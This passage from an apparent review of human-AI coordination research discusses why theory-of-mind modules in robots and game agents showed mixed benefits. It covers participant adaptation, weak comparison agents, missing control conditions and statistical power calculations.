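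Adaptation probably also explains why the burger module and Carroll and colleagues' agent helped less with people than with programs. People differ in how readily they adapt, so results may depend on who takes part. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed their table-carrying robot to allow for these differences.

Some of Zhang's participants said they made sense of the agent by looking for routines, such as whether it always did one job straight after another. Others looked at which jobs it took on and which it left to them. Both methods take some effort, but they can work with an agent that has no model of its partner. In the two groups that could send messages, people found the game easier with the module on, perhaps because they had to adjust less to the agent, but their scores were no better.

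The length of an experiment matters for the same reason. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each person played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent. Zhang's participants played three 500-step games with each version, which gave them much more time to learn its habits. A partner model could help when partners are new to each other but make no difference once they know each other. Researchers could check this by changing the agent's habits halfway through the experiment and reporting scores and each partner's share of the work for every game.

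### What the comparison agent can do

Theory of mind looks more useful when the system it is compared with is poor. The sushi study and the memory-game study both found gains, but the first compared against a silent robot and the second against a robot whose hints were partly random. Gong and colleagues, who found no reliable gain on tasks with a definite goal, started with language models that were already capable. One reason they suggest for why people didn't prefer either version is that the models' existing theory of mind is good enough for most tasks, so users don't notice small improvements.

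Training on human behaviour can also produce a strong alternative to explicit theory-of-mind modelling. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite Maia, a chess program trained on people's games. In positions with several sensible moves, it correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time without explicitly modelling what the player is thinking.

Even switching a module off may not give a clean comparison. With its theory-of-mind module on, the burger agent also had to work out how to change its play to improve performance, which could have raised scores without any insight into the person. In both versions, another part of the program had the agent work out how to coordinate with the human player to score more. The agent without the module may therefore still have modelled its partner to some extent, which would make the module look less useful than it was.

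None of the robot experiments on false beliefs includes a control agent that helps and speaks as much as the theory-of-mind agent but doesn't model the person. For example, an experiment could compare two robots helping a woman cook. Both would know the same facts, give the same kinds of explanation and make the same number of remarks. One would choose its remarks by what she has missed, while the other would mention whichever recently moved item the recipe needs next, whether or not she saw it move.

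To test whether tracking beliefs helps, an experiment would need some participants to see the sugar being moved and others to miss it. If the theory-of-mind robot did better because it saved its remarks for things people had missed, the benefit would come from tracking beliefs. If both robots did equally well, knowing the recipe and the state of the kitchen would be enough. Jiang's study came close to this design, but its players all began equally ignorant.

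### How small a gain the studies could miss

Some of the disagreement may come from the number of participants. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The smallest difference they can then reliably detect, in standard deviations, is roughly:

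two separate groups: 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

the same people tested both ways: 2.8 ÷ √n

The first formula gives the Manchester study's limit of 0.57. The second gives about 0.34 for the burger study, in which 68 people each played with both versions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.34 is in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two scores.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how much those differences varied. Scores within each condition had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If each person's two scores correlated at 0.5, the differences would also have a standard deviation of about 25 points, and the smallest reliably detectable gain would be about 8.5 points. That is just over half the value of the lowest-value burger, so the study could have missed a small gain from the module. But a gain of 20 points, like the one with the rule-based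 teammate, would almost certainly have shown up, so too few participants can't explain the gap between that result and the one with people.

Small studies can also overestimate effects. The sushi study tested 14 people both ways, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were 0.34 standard deviations, a study that size would detect it only about one time in five, and only when chance made it look much larger. A small study with a big gain and a larger one with no significant gain may therefore be measuring the same modest effect.

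Power also varies between outcomes in the same experiment. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) used 1,000 simulated samples to estimate how often its experiments would give clear results. An experiment with 25 participants would clearly support one of the main hypotheses about communication only 41% of the time. The follow-up experiment had 90% power for how efficient people found the interaction in a difficult condition. This may be one reason some studies find better ratings but no better performance.

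Adding the missing control, a second helpful robot, would require more participants than most of these studies had, because two helpful robots should differ less than a helpful robot and a silent one. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 200 people if each person worked with both robots, or nearly 800 if each person worked with only one.
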